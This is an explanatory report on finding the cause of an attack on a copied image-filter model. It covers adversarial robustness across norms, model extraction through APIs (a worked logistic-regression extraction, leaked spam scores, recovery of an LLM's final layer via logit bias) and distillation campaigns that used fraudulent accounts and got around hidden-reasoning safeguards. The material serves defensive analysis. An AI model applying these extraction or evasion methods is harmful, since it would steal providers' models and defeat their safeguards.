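| Experiment | Images | Under L-infinity attacks | Under L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | MNIST | 88% (0.3) | 35% (1.5) |
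| Tramèr and Boneh | MNIST | 91% (0.3) | 11% (2.0) |
| Maini and colleagues | MNIST | 90% (0.3) | 14% (2.0) |
| Maini and colleagues | CIFAR10 | 51% (0.03) | 57% (0.5) |

The digit results support the second assumption well, and Tramèr and Boneh found a likely reason for them. Nearly every pixel in an MNIST image is black or white, and the first layer of their L-infinity model had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. An L-infinity attacker can't push a black pixel past that threshold, but an L2 attacker with a limit of 2 can turn four pixels from black to white, since √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

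On CIFAR10 photographs, Maini and colleagues' L-infinity model classified 57.3% of images correctly under L2 attacks, close to the 61.6% achieved by a model they had trained specifically against L2 attacks. Under L1 attacks, the L-infinity model classified only 16.0% correctly. An investigator therefore can't assume that a norm missing from the test plan explains a successful attack in that norm. Whether it does depends on the images, the limits and which norm was missing.

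The records may also list a norm as tested when the test was too weak to reveal much. Madry's team had measured their digit model's resistance to L2 attacks and reported that half the images withstood changes of size 5 or more. Schott and colleagues put that size at 1.4. Most of their gradient-based L2 attacks left the model at least 88% accurate, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's answers, cut its accuracy to 37%. The threshold also explains this, because below it small changes to a pixel have no effect on the loss. The attacker then has no gradient to follow, even though a larger change would succeed. Researchers call this gradient masking. Maini and colleagues found a more extreme case on CIFAR10, where a model trained on an L1 attack scored 69.1% against that attack and 7.9% against a wider set of L1 attacks.

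#### Covering several norms at once

Training against every norm, instead of leaving some out, can't always make a classifier robust to all of them. Tramèr and Boneh proved this using an artificial task in which a classifier predicts whether a label is +1 or −1. It can use one strong clue, which usually equals the label, and many weak clues, each only slightly more likely to indicate the right label than the wrong one. An L-infinity attacker can shift every weak clue a little, which is enough to reverse what they indicate together, but can't reverse the strong one. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1 but can't shift all the weak ones as much as the L-infinity attacker can. Whichever clues the classifier relies on, one of the attackers can defeat it. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error rate of at least 1/2, so none does better than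 always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh note that their task is much simpler than real data, and they found a milder conflict in experiments on real images. They trained models either on the most harmful attack for each image or on all the attacks together. On CIFAR10, separate models reached 71.0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks and 66.2% against L1 attacks. The best single model reached 61.1% when the attacker could choose between the two. On MNIST, with three norms, the best model reached only about 52%, partly because of gradient masking. The computation needed for training also grew in proportion to the number of attack types.

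Maini and colleagues did better by combining the norms within one attack. At each iteration, their method tries a step in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Models trained this way reached 58.4% accuracy on MNIST and 47.0% on CIFAR10 against attackers who could use any of L1, L2 and L-infinity. The CIFAR10 model trained on L-infinity alone scored 15.6% on the same test. The combined model was less accurate on unaltered photographs, classifying 81.1% correctly, against 90.2% for the model trained only on L2.

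When Maini and colleagues left L2 out of the combined training on MNIST, accuracy under an L2 version of PGD fell by only 2%. This may be because L2 lies between the two remaining norms, L1 and L-infinity. According to *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Croce and Hein have shown that guarantees against L1 and L-infinity attacks yield a guarantee for every norm in this family. A developer could therefore have a good reason to leave L2 out of a test plan. But Maini and colleagues caution that there is no principled reason to expect a defense to work against attacks it was not built for.

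These experiments used small images and models that are now old, so their percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for current systems. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* distinguishes methods that assume developers know every attack in advance from methods for attacks they don't know about, a problem called unforeseen robustness. It builds on adversarial training to adapt a model as new attacks appear, so developers don't need a complete threat model at the start. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for replacing norm limits with training on changes generated by a model of how the data vary.

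### What practitioners' threat models leave out

A company may fail to test for an attack because it judged the risk to be low or because nobody there had heard of it. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning, suggests that such ignorance is common. Of the respondents, 82% said they knew about machine learning and 34.5% about security, but only 28.7% said they knew about attacks on machine learning. The real share is probably lower, because the researchers recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolbox that tests models against attacks, and some people who declined to take part said they knew too little about the subject.

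Respondents who knew more about these attacks also worried more about them. Those who dismissed an attack often did so because they thought their application or the way they had deployed the model made it infeasible. This reasoning can be sound when, for example, a model reads only sensors inside a locked factory, where an outsider has few chances to alter its inputs. But the reasoning can become outdated if the company later puts the same model behind a public interface.

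Grosse and colleagues found no link between an organization's size and its exposure to attacks. Organizations that had been exposed to threats, or expected to be targets, differed from others in how many defenses they had. Some threat models may therefore reflect what has already happened to a company more than what could happen. Their survey also cites earlier interviews by Kumar and colleagues with 28 organizations, whose largest concern was poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. A company with that priority could easily neglect attacks that alter the inputs to a finished model.

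Even a specialist's threat model can concentrate on the wrong attackers. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, is about the gap between research and practice. To compute a gradient, an attacker needs the model itself or a good copy, and cruder methods may be enough. Skylight Cyber got malware past Cylance by appending text from a game, and the change didn't have to be small. Somebody trying to post a banned picture might crop it, add a thick border or photograph it on a screen. Any of these can change most of the pixel values by far more than the usual norm limits allow, while leaving the picture recognizable. A company could test thoroughly in every norm and still miss the tricks its users were most likely to try.

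### Hindsight and foreseeability

Critics of this view object that investigators can always find an untested attack after an incident. There are practically endless ways to alter an image, and any test plan is finite. An investigator can describe the attack so specifically that no plan would have included it.

Developers who conscientiously test two attacks can still face the complaint that they never tested a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR10 model against L-infinity changes and against small rotations and shifts of the image. The model classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one type of change for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix a weaker version of each. On MNIST, allowing mixtures lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

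Defenders of the view can reply that a gap in the threat model counts as a fault only if the developers could have foreseen the attack. To judge this, the investigator must describe the attack in the detail a test plan would use, such as "L2 changes made with a copy of the model", and not by the exact pixels involved. The investigator must also go by what was known when the developers last had a reasonable chance to revise the plan. An attack invented after that may have caused the incident, but its absence from the plan isn't negligence.

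Published testing guidance gives investigators a firmer standard than their own sense of what was obvious. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) names L0, L2 and L-infinity as the most used norms. It describes about twenty ways of generating altered inputs, including FGSM, PGD and the Boundary Attack. Some need full knowledge of the model, while others need none. The list also includes rotations and other spatial changes, so it isn't limited to attacks based on those norms. Developers who left one of these techniques out of their tests after July 2024 would find it hard to argue that nobody could have thought of it.

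Tools for such tests are also easy to find, and a company has less excuse for skipping a test that is well known and easy to run. Schott and colleagues ran many of their attacks with Foolbox, a public software package, and so did Maini and colleagues. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack, which works in L0, L2 and L-infinity, and AutoAttack, a set of four complementary attacks that needs no tuning.

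A published list can be too demanding a standard, though. ETSI's technical report describes suitable methods but doesn't require anyone to use all of them. If investigators treated every entry as compulsory, they could fault almost any developer, since each technique also has settings the developer could have varied. The report also discusses criteria for deciding when testing has gone far enough, so an investigator could reasonably ask whether the company had chosen such a criterion, met it, and recorded why it left certain attacks out.

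A list can also be too lenient. Cropping a picture is an obvious trick, so a company selling an image filter should expect it even if no standards body has listed it. Foreseeability has to depend on the product and its likely attackers as well as on the research literature. Otherwise a company could be excused for ignoring the most common attacks on its product because researchers found them too simple to publish.

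Investigators should also separate attacks that nobody tested from attacks that the company tested, failed to stop and accepted. Even Maini and colleagues' best CIFAR10 model was wrong on more than half the photographs when the attacker could choose among three norms. A company that ran that test in 2019 would have learned that many attacks succeeded and that no known training method stopped them all. If it then sold the model, its threat model already covered these attacks and it had accepted the risk, so an incident report that blamed insufficient testing would be wrong.

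### The missing L2 test in the copied image filter

The attack on the copied image filter was foreseeable if the company built the filter after July 2024, because ETSI's document covers each part of the attack. The document includes L2 among the three norms it names and explains that attackers without access to a model can train a substitute from the model's answers to their queries. It also says that altered inputs that fool one model often fool another, even when the two have different architectures or training data. If the company built the filter before 2024, it would have had a better excuse for not testing for the attack. Schott and colleagues had published the weakness of L-infinity training in 2018, but the survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that many practitioners wouldn't have known about such work.

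Before blaming the missing norm, the investigator should measure the attacker's changes to the images in L-infinity as well as L2, because a change can be small in both. For example, an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 numbers moves each number by only about 0.009, well inside an L-infinity limit of 0.031. If most of the successful changes were within the limit the company had trained for, the filter had failed against changes it was trained to resist, and the choice of norm would explain very little. If most of the successful images had a few pixels that moved much further than the limit, the missing norm would be a much more plausible explanation.

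The investigator should also find out why the company tested only L-infinity attacks. Perhaps the engineers followed published work. They may also have reasoned that the strongest attacks require the model's internals, which no outsider had, so further testing wasn't worth the expense. Practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey dismissed attacks on similar grounds. That reasoning would have been mistaken here, because the API allowed unlimited queries, which let an outsider build a working substitute for those internals.

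## The view that the cause is too much access through the API

People who blame the API for the copying of the image filter argue that the copy made the attacker's later steps much easier, and that the company could have prevented the copying with a query limit, which an engineer can set in an afternoon. The argument is older than today's language models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services from Amazon, Google, BigML and others that let customers train a model and query it online. A copy can save an attacker the fee for each query, reveal something about the private data used to train the model, or help the attacker get past a spam filter or malware detector. Owners who worry about these uses rely on the model staying secret, but the researchers found that none of the APIs they investigated kept it secret.

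### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction usually takes four steps:

1. The attacker gets access to the API and chooses a set of inputs.
2. The attacker sends the inputs and records the answers.
3. The attacker uses these pairs to calculate the model's parameters, or to train a new model that gives the same answers.
4. The attacker compares the copy with the original on fresh inputs, and sends more queries if they disagree too often.

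The attacker never touches the model file, although an investigator may find it hard to tell the result from a stolen one.

Logistic regression, a simple and popular classifier, shows how little access this can require. With two input features, the model computes a score *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights and *b* is a constant called the bias. It then converts the score to a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Anyone who receives the probability can recover the score, because *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), called the log-odds. Suppose an attacker sends three inputs to a model with unknown weights.

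| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* = 1, so *w*₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | *w*₂ + *b* = −2, so *w*₂ = −1 |

The attacker now has the entire model. They can work out its answer to any input without sending another query and calculate the smallest change to an input that would alter the answer.

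A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one bias, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to copy it. Tramèr and colleagues copied a series of such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. On Google's service, such an attack would have cost less than $0.10. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner trained the model on, so copying a model that was expensive to train can cost just as little.

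A limit of 200 queries per customer would not have prevented any of these attacks. The root cause given in the sample answer about the copied image filter, "unlimited queries", is therefore too crude. It combines three conditions that a provider can change separately: how many queries a customer may send (volume), how much each answer reveals (detail), and whether the provider knows who is asking (identity).

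Detailed answers and a large number of queries can partly substitute for each other. Suppose the API in the example returned only "yes" for probabilities above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. It returns "no" at (0, 0) and "yes" at (1, 0), so the answer changes somewhere between them. The attacker can locate this change, at *x*₁ = 0.5, to within 0.001 in ten queries by repeatedly testing the midpoint. A similar search along the other axis finds a change at *x*₂ = −1. These two points determine the line 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1 = 0, which separates the two answers. After about 25 queries instead of three, the attacker can predict every yes or no, though not the probabilities.

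Tramèr and colleagues measured this trade-off on larger models. The table gives the average number of queries they needed to make a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of test inputs.

| Model copied | API returns probabilities | API returns only labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

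Withholding the probabilities made the attack take 20 to 100 times as much work, but it was still cheap. Amazon then charged $0.0001 per prediction, so 108,200 predictions would have cost about $11.

### Answers that reveal more than customers need

Proofpoint sells software that filters a company's incoming email. The software scored messages for spam and wrote scores into each email's header, which most readers never look at. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect these scores, train a copycat model on them, and use it to write emails that would score well. Researchers had shown this in 2019 under the name Proof Pudding. AVID (2023), an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, records that they used what they learned from the copy to get emails past the live system.

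The researchers didn't need a Proofpoint account, because each email served as a query. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how a sender could get the scores. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, and the customer had not set the software to reject such mail, the software scored the message and passed it to the customer's own mail server. That server returned the message to the sender with the scores still in the header.

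Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, a low severity. It said the copied score was an interim one that the product didn't use directly to block spam, that Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a newer engine that this technique could not copy. These are good reasons to think the attack would have been less useful against a typical customer, but they don't show that the exposed scores were harmless, given AVID's account of the live bypass.

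The remedies Proofpoint suggested support the view that the answers revealed too much. Proofpoint recommended rejecting mail to nonexistent addresses, and said customers could also remove the scores from the header with "no impact on product effectiveness". Some customers, however, used the scores to see the filter's results in other software. An investigator could therefore identify a specific kind of access, an alternative that was available at the time, and a minor drawback to that alternative.

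#### Recovering the last layer of a language model

The excess detail was harder to notice in commercial language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of models that OpenAI offered only through an API (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). This layer multiplies the model's internal state, a list of *h* numbers, by a table of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. The open Llama models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and an *h* between 4,096 and 8,192.

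In a toy model with three tokens and *h* = 2, the weights always make the third score the sum of the other two. An attacker who doesn't know this sends three prompts and receives the scores (2, 3, 5), (1, 0, 1) and (5, 3, 8). The last list equals the first plus three times the second, so it adds nothing new. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, which shows that *h* is 2. The number of independent lists is the rank of the matrix they form, which can't exceed *h*. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the rank stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true *h*. The same lists also reveal the layer's weights, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that mixes them.

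No commercial API known to the researchers returned full lists of scores. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. An attacker could boost four unlikely tokens enough to move them into the top five. The attacker could then compare their log-probabilities with that of the token that was originally most likely, subtract the boost to get their original scores relative to that token, and repeat the process with the next four.

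With OpenAI's permission, the team found the size of a model called ada for $1 and extracted its whole final layer for $4. Finding the size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost $200. The team estimated that extracting that model's final layer would cost about $2,000, but did not do it. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

The attack on ada's final layer took millions of queries, but at these prices the number was hardly an obstacle. The combination of two features mattered more, since the attack is ten times cheaper, according to Carlini and colleagues, when a customer can both set a logit bias and see log-probabilities. Advocates of the design view could claim this case too, because the method works only when *h* is smaller than the vocabulary, and a different final layer would defeat it with some loss of efficiency. The practical harm was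 also small, as the researchers saw no immediate consequences of learning the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

### Distillation through disguised accounts

An attacker can acquire a language model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The new model learns from the text of the answers, so the attacker mainly needs many answers. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Bieringer and colleagues define model stealing as copying a model without the owner's consent, which would cover unauthorized distillation.

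OpenAI accused the Chinese firm DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, OpenAI said that Chinese firms were using "third-party routers" to get around its restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically.

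Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed counts. In February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it attributed over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese firms using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported larger numbers and more firms in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Firm accused | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
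|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |

Each figure is a minimum. Anthropic had also told two US senators in June that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two totals can't be added.

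MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign is a good example of high-volume API use. Anthropic says it detected the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Any one prompt could look harmless, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full. The signs of distillation were tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, spread across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

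The firms allegedly got access without revealing who they were. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the firms used proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

Spreading requests over many accounts makes each account look ordinary. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, using a network of 5,380 accounts, and saved at least some of the answers for training. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day. Xiaomi's alleged campaign averaged about 13 requests per account per day. It would be a mistake to blame these cases on a missing query limit, because a limit low enough to stop them would also have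 stopped most honest customers.

#### The replies to the accusations

The accused firms, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have said little, and had not responded to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February. In July, after American claims that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model was based on stolen intellectual property, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

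The US government made a more detailed accusation on September 8, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies said distillation was at the core of these firms' development, and that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

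China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. It called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American developers use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. The double-standard charge has some merit, since Computer Weekly notes that many people have accused the American developers of training on other people's data without permission. But defending distillation in general doesn't answer the allegation about false identities and stolen cards.

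The evidence for the campaigns is substantial but one-sided. Anthropic says it identified the firms from internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic competes with the accused firms and cites the campaigns in support of export controls on advanced chips. The agencies' advisory adds official support, but it contains a dating error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, although Anthropic released that model in late September of that year.

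The harm is also harder to measure than the traffic. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the firms' gains were substantial, but Anthropic could not say precisely how large they were.

### What each restriction costs honest users

Rate limits reduce the number of queries each account can make. They work best when copying a model takes many queries and the attacker has few accounts. At 1,000 queries a day, somebody copying the small neural network from its labels would need 109 days with one account, but could finish in a day by using 109 accounts. A limit this low would also make the API useless to a website that has to check a million pictures a day.

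Carlini and colleagues considered a more selective limit that would cap only the number of logit-bias queries for any one prompt, since few honest customers would need thousands. Their attack could still succeed if one person posed as many customers. To prevent that, the provider would have to record and pool everyone's queries, which would create a serious privacy risk.

A provider can give **coarser answers** by rounding its probabilities, but mild rounding gives very little protection. If the API in the worked example had returned 0.27, 0.73 and 0.12, the attacker would still have calculated a bias of −0.99 and weights of 1.99 and −1.00, almost the true values. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attacks on logistic regression with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened them, but they still worked far better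 than attacks using labels alone.

Withholding probabilities altogether affects customers who need to know how confident the model is, for instance so that a person can review doubtful cases. Removing logit bias affects developers who use it to control a model's output. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of tokens the model must not produce, which would preserve some of these uses and still block their attack. They also consider adding random noise to the scores, which could make the model less useful to everyone.

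Coarser answers offer less protection against distillation, because the text used to train the student model is the same text that customers pay for. Developers can still hide the reasoning a model produces before its answer, and Claude now gives a summary of it instead. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving an encoded reference to the hidden reasoning and then getting Claude to convert it back into text in a new session. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that lead up to Claude's reasoning, since such edits are a common way to extract it. Developers with honest reasons to make these edits presumably lost that ability too.

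Query monitoring restricts accounts with suspicious combinations of volume and identity, while leaving ordinary customers' access unchanged. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and individual subscriptions with enterprise-level traffic. A startup whose product suddenly becomes popular could look much the same. The agencies also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. This seems riskier, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and not know to complain.

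Monitoring can fail against an attacker who adapts. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier systems for detecting extraction and evasion attacks were often vulnerable to attack themselves. Attackers can also switch to another model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from its Fable model after the safeguards degraded the results. It says Zhipu then moved to an older Claude model and a rival American developer's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

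**Identity checks** make it harder for one attacker to pose as thousands of customers, which makes rate limits more effective. Anthropic now asks some users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. Honest users have to hand over personal documents, which some can't or won't do. Targeting the checks spares most customers this, but the provider has to notice something suspicious first.

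Even a thorough check at sign-up can't detect a key stolen from a genuine customer. It also can't help when the attacker sends no queries. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese firm, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, logged and sold by the intermediaries those people had used.

### Whether access is a fault or the product

One objection to blaming the API is that a provider must give customers access to have a business at all, so calling access the root cause explains nothing. The provider sells answers to queries, and the person copying the model buys them. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for lawyers, observes that in model extraction "the attacker uses the system exactly as designed", only on a larger scale and with more sophisticated queries. Tramèr and colleagues likewise never bypassed a password or an access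 control.

The objection is right about access in general, but providers also provide access that they never meant to sell. Proofpoint's customers paid for a spam filter, which worked equally well without scores in the headers. OpenAI's customers had uses for logit bias and for log-probabilities, but far fewer would have needed both in the same query. In both cases, an investigator can identify access that the provider could have withheld while still delivering what its customers had paid for. Providing that access is a fault in the same sense as choosing a design when a better one was available.

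Defenders of the access view have a different reply for the distillation campaigns, where the attackers wanted the product itself. They can say that the firms did not use the service as Anthropic sold it, because its terms excluded them and, if Anthropic's account is right, they got in by fraud. This answers the objection well, but it makes the fault a failure to enforce the provider's rules about who may have access. Lowering the query limit for everyone would be a poor remedy for that.

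The objection that "too much access through the API" poorly describes the cause is strongest when genuine customers ask ordinary questions and someone later sells the answers. The provider gave each customer only what it had agreed to sell them, so it could prevent the copying only by controlling what customers and intermediaries do with the answers.

### The open API in the copied image filter

Before blaming the API for the copied filter, the investigator should find out what the API returned. If it returned a confidence score with each verdict, the company should ask whether its customers used the scores. A website that only blocked flagged pictures didn't need them, and withholding them would probably have forced the attacker to send many more queries. If the API returned only "flagged" or "allowed", the company had no further detail to withhold.

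The number of queries allowed is more to blame. The attacker used a single account, so even a simple limit would have slowed the copying or forced the attacker to open more accounts. The company could have based each customer's limit on the number of pictures that customer's website normally received, which would have had little effect on honest customers.

The limit might have had to be strict, though, because an attacker doesn't need a perfect copy. Tramèr and colleagues cite work from the same year by Papernot and others, who built substitute models that agreed with the original about 80% of the time. Altered inputs that fooled the substitute were still highly likely to fool the original. A limit set to prevent a 99% accurate copy could therefore have allowed one accurate enough for this attack.

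Checking customers' identities would probably have been the most practical measure. Anthropic has to screen a very large number of users, but the filter's customers were websites, and a company can reasonably ask a business for its registration and web address before giving it an account. An attacker with no website would then have had to fake one, steal a customer's key or find a reseller.

Such limits might or might not have stopped a determined attacker, but they would certainly have left one route open. Anybody could upload a picture to a customer's site and see whether it appeared. Each upload would have shown the attacker one of the filter's results, much as each bounced email gave the researchers one of Proofpoint's scores, and the filter company would have recorded the query as coming from an honest customer. This route would have been slower, and the sites could have banned people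 who kept uploading forbidden images. But the company could not have closed it through its API, because the websites had bought the filter to decide which pictures the public would see.

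## The view that no single cause explains an incident

The explanations given so far for the copied image filter depend on one another. The open API would have led to less damage if the filter had been harder to fool, and the missing L2 test would have mattered less if the attacker hadn't had a copy to practice on. People who study accidents in hospitals, aircraft and chemical plants are used to causes that depend on one another. Some of them think investigators should stop looking for a root cause, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

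### Faults that do little harm alone

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook writes that organizations running hazardous systems, such as hospitals and power companies, add backup equipment, training, procedures and inspections over time. These defenses usually stop a single fault from causing a disaster. Some flaws always remain, partly because removing them all would cost too much and partly because it is hard to foresee how a minor flaw might contribute to an accident. A disaster therefore requires several flaws at once, each of which is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

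Cook concludes that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong", and that people do it to satisfy a social need to blame something specific. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post about software outages, agrees and gives three more reasons: engineers who are uncomfortable talking about failure want to get the investigation over with, a complicated failure is hard to keep in one's head, and hindsight makes the cause look simpler than it was.

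Cook's argument assumes that a system has many layers of defense, so it fits some AI systems better than others. When researchers got malware past Cylance's antivirus product, nothing else on the machine stopped it. A defender of Cook's view could rightly call the lack of a second defense a contributing factor, but an investigator can add missing defenses to any list, so a long list isn't evidence that the system was complex.

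Cook also doubts that repairs aimed at the last accident achieve much. The mix of flaws keeps changing, so the same accident was already very unlikely to happen again, and each new safeguard makes the system more complicated. But attacks do recur, because someone who has found a combination of flaws that works will use it again and may tell others. It is therefore worth blocking the same attack even if the deeper problems remain.

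### Accidents as failures of control

In some accidents it is hard to find any fault. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded during a restart in 2014, although its protection devices worked as designed. Operators were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did react, and gas built up. An automatic device then closed to keep liquid out of the exhaust system, but this also trapped the gas.

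Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks investigators should treat such an accident as a failure of control. In this model a system is safe as long as it stays within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A controller, which can be a person or a program, enforces these constraints. It chooses actions using a process model, which is its estimate of the system's current state, and feedback keeps that estimate up to date. At Moerdijk the operators' process model was wrong. They thought the alarms and pressure changes were normal for a restart, and added heat because they had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising.

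The same model applies to the people who supervise the operators. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst didn't react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Similar reactions had already occurred at other Shell plants. Dutch regulators mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. Leveson separates such systemic causes from the events and from the conditions that directly produced them, such as a badly designed valve. The events are usually specific to one accident, whereas a systemic cause, such as failing to review changes, can contribute to many. Leveson therefore expects the largest gains from correcting systemic causes.

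This account suits software well. According to Leveson, software usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended in a setting where that is unsafe, much as the Cylance model did. Leveson also says that STPA, which is based on the same accident model and finds hazards in advance, covers deliberate harm as well as accidents.

Leveson invented these methods, so comparisons by other people matter, but there are few good ones. In the comparison Leveson considers most useful, published in 2022, experts applied HAZOP, a standard way of looking for deviations in an industrial process, to part of a fertilizer plant. They recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement about closing a valve, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. This is evidence that an older method can miss important interactions, but it comes from one plant, and neither method was used to investigate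 an attack.

### How a CAST analysis proceeds

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is Leveson's method for investigating a loss that has already happened. Lecture notes from MIT, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, give roughly this order of work:

1. Identify the loss, the hazardous condition that led to it, and the constraint that should have prevented that condition.
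2. Describe the physical events, including any equipment that failed and any working parts that interacted unsafely.
3. Identify who or what controlled those events directly, then who controlled the controllers. Add further people and organizations when they help to explain a gap already found.
4. For each of them, record its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions or omissions, its mistaken beliefs, and the circumstances in which it made its decisions.
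5. Look for missing or misleading information passing between them.

The notes apply this to Comair flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from a runway too short for it. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The notes use an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, and the table gives some of his findings.

| Controller | Unsafe action or omission | Belief behind it |
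|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Turned onto runway 26 and didn't check its heading against the compass | They had reached runway 22 |
| Air traffic controller | Cleared the takeoff without confirming where the plane was | The plane had reached runway 22 |
| Comair | Left a local notice out of the crew's papers, although the airport had faxed it | The airport's broadcast to pilots would include such notices |
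| Airport authority | Changed a taxiway and put up only minimal signs | Complying with federal guidelines was enough |

An investigator could have stopped at the first row and recorded pilot error. The third row is more informative, because Comair relied on a broadcast that didn't include all the local notices. Each organization had left a gap that it expected another to fill. The controller was also doing two jobs alone, after the control tower's requests for more staff went unanswered.

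Analysts use CAST to find out why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. According to a summary of the method on Ecosyste.ms, the words "should have" and "if only" are signs of hindsight bias. One example is the complaint that the filter company should have tested L2 changes, which may be justified but doesn't explain why competent engineers left the test out.

### Frameworks for AI incidents

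Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this tradition to AI agents. They sort causes into three groups:

- System factors are development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its inputs and tools.
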